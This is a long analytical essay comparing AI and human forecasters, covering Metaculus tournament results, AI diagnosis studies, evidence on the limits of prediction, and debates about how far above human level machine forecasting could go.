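Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get selected, and then combined each team's forecasts.

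The head-to-head score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A negative score means that the Pros did better. A score of −20 is like giving 57% to the actual outcome when the Pros gave it 70%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, give the series so far:

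| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is derived from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a modest lead for either side. The score hardly changed between spring and summer, but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

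Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in summer four of the ten did. The summer bot team nearly matched the Pro team because combining forecasts cancels some of the errors of individual bots. Including weaker bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

In spring the Pros also did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice (−5.02) questions, and ahead on numeric ones (3.47). These figures come from few questions, and Metaculus warns against giving them much weight. All the spring questions were settled within a few months, so the tournament doesn't measure skill at predicting further ahead.

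Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest where they compete with the site's human users. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot by the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, but he considers these contests more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons with the best humans.

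### Diagnosing difficult cases

Doctors also make judgements under uncertainty, and they have to decide what information to collect before making a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a 2025 Microsoft test that used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI first sees a short summary of a case. A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the record and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test. The score depends on both the final diagnosis and the cost of visits and tests. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians who suggest diagnoses and choose tests.

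Fortune (2025) reported that MAI-DxO got 85% of the cases right and was four times as accurate as the physicians. But the physicians could not look anything up, although doctors normally can, so the comparison probably exaggerates the AI's advantage.

The test differs from medical practice in other ways. The journal picks unusual and instructive cases, for which a hospital would normally bring in specialists. Every case also has a known diagnosis, whereas many real patients have minor complaints that go away without one. A high score on the journal's cases therefore doesn't show how often a system would raise false alarms among ordinary patients. If 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a system flags all 10 but also 1% of the others, only 10 of its roughly 110 alarms are correct. The percentage of correct diagnoses also doesn't show whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

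In a separate study from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. They tested it at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). This makes it less likely that Microsoft's result holds only for journal cases. But neither study shows that patients would recover more often if a machine made the decisions.

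### Where machines are ahead, level and behind

Machines clearly outperform people at tasks that consist of combining many recorded facts. This was already true of Meehl's formulas. It is now true of weather forecasts, and most likely of ForecastBench's dataset questions and diagnosis from written records. De Neufville thinks the main reason is speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can work out from past cases what a person would have to guess. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

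On ordinary questions about politics, economics and world events over the next few months, the best specialised AI systems, which search for information and combine several forecasts, are about as accurate as superforecasters and professionals. Some companies say their systems are already well ahead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because people who lost money are less likely to talk about it.

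AI systems appear to be worse than the best people at conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if a certain party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts whom Scott Alexander interviewed for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought in November that AI had improved at them but was still worse than top superforecasters. An agent needs conditional forecasts to choose between actions, so this weakness matters more for planning than one would guess from the ForecastBench scores.

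Good Judgment says that AI systems also struggle to write clear forecasting questions about complex topics. In its trials, the systems wrote questions that assumed the existence of data that did not exist, and they did not make clear what would count as a yes. Good Judgment is a company with an interest in the answer, and no benchmark yet measures this skill.

On some subjects, humans and machines both forecast badly. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

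## How much better than human models a machine's could become

On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. People may have been close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case machines will stop improving at about the same level. Or machines may continue to improve beyond human level. Premise 4 holds only if the first explanation is true. It depends on the room above human level, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance.

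### Football, films and families

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how much more accurate prediction markets are than very simple formulas. Market prices combine the knowledge of many people, often with money at stake, so a small difference would suggest that most of this knowledge adds little accuracy.

For American football, their formula starts from the 58% of games that home teams win and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent shares of wins. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 6, its chance of winning is

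0.58 + (0.75 − 0.375)/2 ≈ 77%

For films, the formula predicts the opening weekend's takings from the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before. Goel and colleagues also tested a baseline that treats every game or film alike:

| Typical error | Baseline | Simple formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin of a football game, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
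| Opening takings of a film, as a factor | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the formula's in football and 6% smaller for films, where the study measured error on a logarithmic scale. In baseball, where enthusiasts collect enormous amounts of data, the two errors were about equal. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

The results fit that conclusion, but gamblers might also all reach the same accuracy because they mostly use the same public information. Private data, such as each player's medical records, could still make forecasts more accurate.

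The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much a large amount of data could improve predictions about families. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams of researchers records on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 facts per family, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best predictions accounted for only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A formula using just four facts per family did almost as well. The teams used many different methods but mostly made errors on the same families.

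This is good evidence that better modelling couldn't have predicted much more from those records. It is weaker evidence about how predictable life outcomes are in general. The teams saw the final outcomes of only about 2,100 families and had six times as many kinds of facts as families, which makes chance patterns easy to find. A government with records of millions of people might do better. But records that end when a child is nine can't show that a parent will lose a job when the child is 13.

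### Whether geopolitical forecasters are near the limit

In a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to geopolitics. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think human limitations rarely matter as much as in chess. They argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

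Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard by outscoring superforecasters working without AI, or by outscoring a leading forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. By that date, public evidence, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity, showed that machines were level with the best people but not clearly ahead. But Ren and Khoja read Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as covering at least a decade, so a few months of parity don't settle whether it is right.

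One can also look for room above human level by comparing forecasts that already exist. If two forecasters do equally well but disagree, the average of their forecasts does better than either. For forecasts a and b, the Brier score of the average is

(a's score + b's score)/2 − (a − b)²/4

Two equally good forecasters whose forecasts differ by 20 percentage points can each improve their Brier score by 0.01 by averaging their forecasts. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bot team and the professional team had nearly equal scores. The spread of their results implies that one team typically gave the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the other, such as 60% against 50%. With that difference, averaging would lower the Brier score by only about 0.0025. This proves that forecasts can be at least slightly better than the professionals'. The possible improvement may be larger,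 because people and bots read the same news and may make many of the same mistakes, which averaging wouldn't remove.

### Alexander's reply to Reeves

Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers behind the 2010 study, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that forecasts from simple statistical models may already be close to the best possible, which would leave little for any intelligence to improve. He isn't sceptical about AI in general, and calls it a big deal that AI has surpassed the best humans in much of mathematics and coding.

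In his August 2026 reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%. He pointed out that the market's gain in football looks small or large depending on the comparison. Knowing which teams were playing, and how good they were, reduced the typical error by 0.8 points. The market reduced it by another 0.4, making the total reduction half as large again. The films formula was also hard to beat, because the number of screens already separates a Disney blockbuster from a small independent film.

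Alexander's second point is that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch if the same kind of athlete always won. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The markets' errors in those games were 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple formula's was 13.5, so the gap was still small. Alexander also asked an AI system to repeat the study with recent data from much larger markets. It reported almost the same results, though he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it. There is therefore still a strong case that predictions of professional sport can't become much more accurate.

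His third point is that geopolitics differs from football. In the football data, always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the markets scored about 0.04 better. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the professionals score 0.13 better than that baseline. They have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would expect to be removable from the football data.

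This shows that we can't apply the football figures to geopolitics, but not that a machine could forecast better than the professionals. Part of their 0.13 improvement over always saying 50% comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. If only 20% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who always says 20% scores 0.16, which is 0.09 better than always saying 50%. The professionals' remaining error of about 0.12 could be mostly reducible or mostly irreducible.

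On some questions, forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. Good Judgment reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, traders shifted sharply towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The Federal Reserve raised rates again later that month. This is a single case, reported by a company that sells the forecasts, but it suggests that prices in even large markets can contain errors that better forecasting could reduce.

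### Three anchors for the best possible forecaster

To estimate the limit, Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus scores. GPT-4 is at 0, the best AI forecasters at about 30, professional forecasters at 35 and a perfect score at about 100. Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, is at 40 to 50. He then offers three "anchors", which are guesses by analogy:

- AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple formulas in the 2010 study. This gives a maximum of 56.
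- AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on other professionals. The gain is 50 − 35 = 15, so the maximum is 65.
- People are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess. Alexander puts the distance in chess at about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and this gives a maximum of around 85.

He translates these scores into probabilities for an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that later happens. On average, the three forecasters would give it 54%, 56% and 62%, a gain of 4 to 12 percentage points over the market.

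These gains are larger than they sound. A well-calibrated forecaster who looked at many markets at 50% would raise the probability for some events and lower it for others, and would sometimes be on the wrong side. For the average over the events that happen to be 54%, the forecaster could say 64% for half of the events and 36% for the rest:

0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

The same calculation for the other anchors gives:

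| Anchor | Maximum score | Average for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market itself | – | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Markets and formulas | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Even at the lowest anchor, a forecaster could therefore bet on either side of such markets and be right 64% of the time. By Kelly's formula, the forecaster's capital would grow about eight times as fast as that of a bettor who is right 55% of the time, until the prices moved.

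The anchors are fragile, as Alexander says. The figure of 50 for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer thought 40 more realistic. At 40, the team's advantage over other professionals would be 5 instead of 15, and the second anchor would fall from 65 to 45. The third anchor, which adds three times that advantage to the team's score, would fall from 85 to 55. (The original figures actually add up to 95, not 85.) The scale is also partly logarithmic, so equal steps on it don't represent equal improvements, and Alexander says he relied on AI for some of the rough arithmetic.

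It is also hard to say whether chess makes the estimate too high or too low. The estimate could be too high because chess has no irreducible uncertainty, so its best players can come closer to a perfect result than any forecaster can. But chess players get quick, clear feedback on every game. Forecasters of wars and elections get much less, so they may have more mistakes left to correct, and the estimate could be too low.

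The trend in AI scores will be better evidence than any of the anchors. Alexander reports that AI systems have been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best of them would need about 22 months to go from 30 to 50, which is the highest estimate of any human team's score. If they level off at around 35 or 40, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much more likely.

### Whether thinking can replace data

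To model the world better than people do, machines would need either better data or better ways of using the same data. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argues that an agent can do little to gain either by itself. He is arguing against Bostrom's scenario of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself and soon far surpasses people.

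Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. If a smarter system can put in more effort and the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that resistance may also rise, for example because the system makes the easy improvements first. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Suppose a system improves by 10% in its first year:

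Resistance constant: after 50 years, 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times the original level
Resistance rising in proportion: after 50 years, 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6 times the original level

To find out which is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which nearly every goal requires. An agent that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect application of the rule.
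- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior probabilities, but without evidence it has no reason to prefer one set to another.
- It can get better data, and this has no fixed limit, but the agent has to interact with the world to collect them.

A machine can improve only the first two by rewriting its own program, and both have a limit. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

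The argument is sound about where the limits are, but it doesn't say how far away they are. Perfect application of Bayes' rule to a long list of hypotheses is far beyond any existing computer, so an agent may have an enormous amount to gain from calculating better. Suppose a computer produces "coin flips" with a known program that starts from a secret number below 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Someone who watches 50 flips sees no pattern and says 50% for the next one. A machine can run the program from every possible starting number and see which one gives those 50 flips. The chance that any wrong number fits is only

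2³² / 2⁵⁰ = 1/2¹⁸ ≈ 1 in 262,000

The machine can then use the same data as the person to predict every later flip, so its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.

Scientists sometimes improve a model by finding a better explanation for data they already have. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, without needing new observations of Mercury.

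An observer needs about 400 flips to tell a real coin that lands heads 45% of the time from a fair one with even moderate confidence, and calculating faster doesn't reduce that number. Faster calculation doesn't help much with the ball on the pinball table either, because the missing information has to come from measurement.

Benthall's argument also concerns a machine that improves alone, but companies regularly give their AI systems new chips and data, and a machine can outperform people even if it needs that help. The four limits apply to people too, and people are far from reaching the first. A formula with equal weights predicts students' success much better than an admissions committee with the same facts, so the committee could predict better without more data.

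### Larger simulations and finer patterns

Sotala measures intelligence by how well an agent uses small amounts of data to predict which actions will further its goals. In the 2017 manuscript of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he accepts that prediction has limits but argues that AI could still do substantially better than people. An earlier version describes two ways it could do so.

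First, a machine could simulate more causes at once. According to Gary Klein's research on experts, which Sotala cites, people's mental simulations can handle only about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would develop after socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from below 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. Less skilled experts named only two causes and couldn't simulate anything. Superforecasters consider more causes, but they combine them partly by feel. One wrote "Feels no-ish, 80%" after listing several reasons for and against a Saudi cut in oil production.

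A machine could put thousands of causes into an explicit model, see which part had failed, and correct it. It could also investigate many sub-questions at once and share the results immediately. Human teams already gain from dividing up the work. In the Good Judgment Project, teams' Brier scores were 0.01 to 0.05 better than those of comparable individuals, on a scale of 0 to 1, even though the members had to read much of the same material and write to one another about it.

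The second way is to find patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers have used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Sotala argues that whether a subject is predictable therefore depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasters knew of hardly any reliable signs and relied mostly on guesswork until theory and instruments improved.

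The Fragile Families Challenge is the best evidence against Sotala's expectation. The teams could use thousands of facts and any method they liked, but their predictions were very little better than those made from four facts. Each cause added to a model is another possible source of error, and a few hundred cases are too few to learn how a thousand causes interact. However, Sotala's own evidence suggests that large gains don't always need large models. Superforecasters could predict much further ahead than other participants in their tournament, yet they can't have considered vastly more causes, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions.

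Some events will remain impossible for any simulation to predict. Kahneman and Klein point out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No records kept beforehand could have revealed the sex of those eggs. But an agent can still benefit from predicting the consequences of such an accident sooner than its rivals do.

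### Where the model is exact

In chess, the rules determine exactly what each move does, so the player's model of the board has no errors. Only the amount the player can calculate limits how well it plays. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to check, so perfect play is still unknown.

Chess computers kept improving after they passed the best human players. People have studied chess for centuries, so if there were something special about the human level, we would expect to see it in chess. Alexander measures the computers' lead by the handicap a computer can give a top player and still win. In the early years, playing without one pawn was enough to erase the computer's advantage. The handicap is now about 2.4 pawns, and the third pawn is taking only a little longer than the first two did. Top players were therefore at least 2.4 pawns below perfect play,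 and nobody knows how much larger the full gap is.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean similarly tests every step against fixed rules, so an agent can find out for certain whether a step is valid. The difficulty is finding steps that lead to the theorem. In 2026, AI systems found proofs for several famous open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

These domains also avoid Benthall's obstacle, because programs can produce their own data by calculation, without waiting for the world to respond. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and a program that looks for proofs can test as many attempts as its computers allow. Some of Alexander's readers objected that self-play makes chess unusually easy for machines. He replied that the comparison was meant to show how far people are from perfect play, not how easily machines can learn.

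The objection still matters for premise 4, because chess and proofs show only that people can be far from the limit on problems where they are held back by how much they can calculate. Some practical problems are like this too. An agent can run software to see whether it works, and engineers know the equations for a bridge or a spacecraft's orbit well enough to test designs on a computer. Predicting an election is different, because nobody has rules to calculate from.

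### The estimate of 10³⁰ years

The weather lies between these extremes. Forecasters know the physics well but can't measure the atmosphere exactly. For a long time, it seemed clear that no machine could learn to predict the weather from past records alone.

The oldest way to forecast the weather from past records is to find a day with weather much like today's and predict that what happened next will happen again. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article about forecasting El Niño, cites a calculation that the meteorologist Huug van den Dool published in 1994. To find two matching weather patterns over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere, forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of records, which is about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

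The number is so large because every independent feature of the weather has to match at the same time. Suppose that each feature has a 1 in 10 chance of matching on a given day:

3 features: 10³ days ≈ 3 years
10 features: 10¹⁰ days ≈ 27 million years
33 features: 10³³ days ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ years

Today's AI weather models learned from about 40 years of records, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The calculation was right, since nobody has found two matching weather patterns across a whole hemisphere, but people mistook a limit on one method for a limit on all forecasting from data.

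Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons why the AI models need so much less data. Looking for a match uses only one past day, while a neural network uses every day in the record to learn a general rule for how the weather changes over a short step. At one step every six hours, 40 years contain about 58,000 examples. The models can also learn from similar events in other regions, so a storm over Japan may help them forecast one over the Atlantic. The old calculation may also have assumed too many independent features. The coarse records leave out the small disturbances whose errors grow fastest, so a model can do well without the near-perfect match that the calculation required.

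The original work looked for a single matching day, but it also proposed a possible solution, which was to combine several past patterns into an artificial match. This worked clearly better in at least one case. A forecaster with three patterns that are each wrong in different places may be able to construct a fourth that is right nearly everywhere.

Meteorologists produce the 40 years of records by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the gaps. The AI models therefore started with much of what people had already learned about the atmosphere. A machine with only thermometer and barometer readings might have needed far more data, though surely not 10³⁰ years of it.

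Other claimed limits rest on the same kind of counting. Landgrebe and Smith argued from the number of possible conversations, and Lawrence from the number of possible futures. Neither number limits an agent that can learn patterns shared by many conversations, or group possible futures and predict which group will occur. When someone argues that a task needs an impossible amount of data or computing, we should first check whether this is true of every method or only the one they considered.

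The twelve-bounce limit in pinball passes this check, because no method can make up for a measurement that is too imprecise. The Fragile Families result only partly passes, because it covers 160 teams' methods on one set of records. It makes a much better method unlikely for those records but gives little evidence about other records.

Weather forecasting also shows that a machine's models can surpass human ones without being much better. Physics-based forecasts were already good when AI models overtook them, and an extra day's warning of a cyclone is valuable but isn't a different kind of ability.
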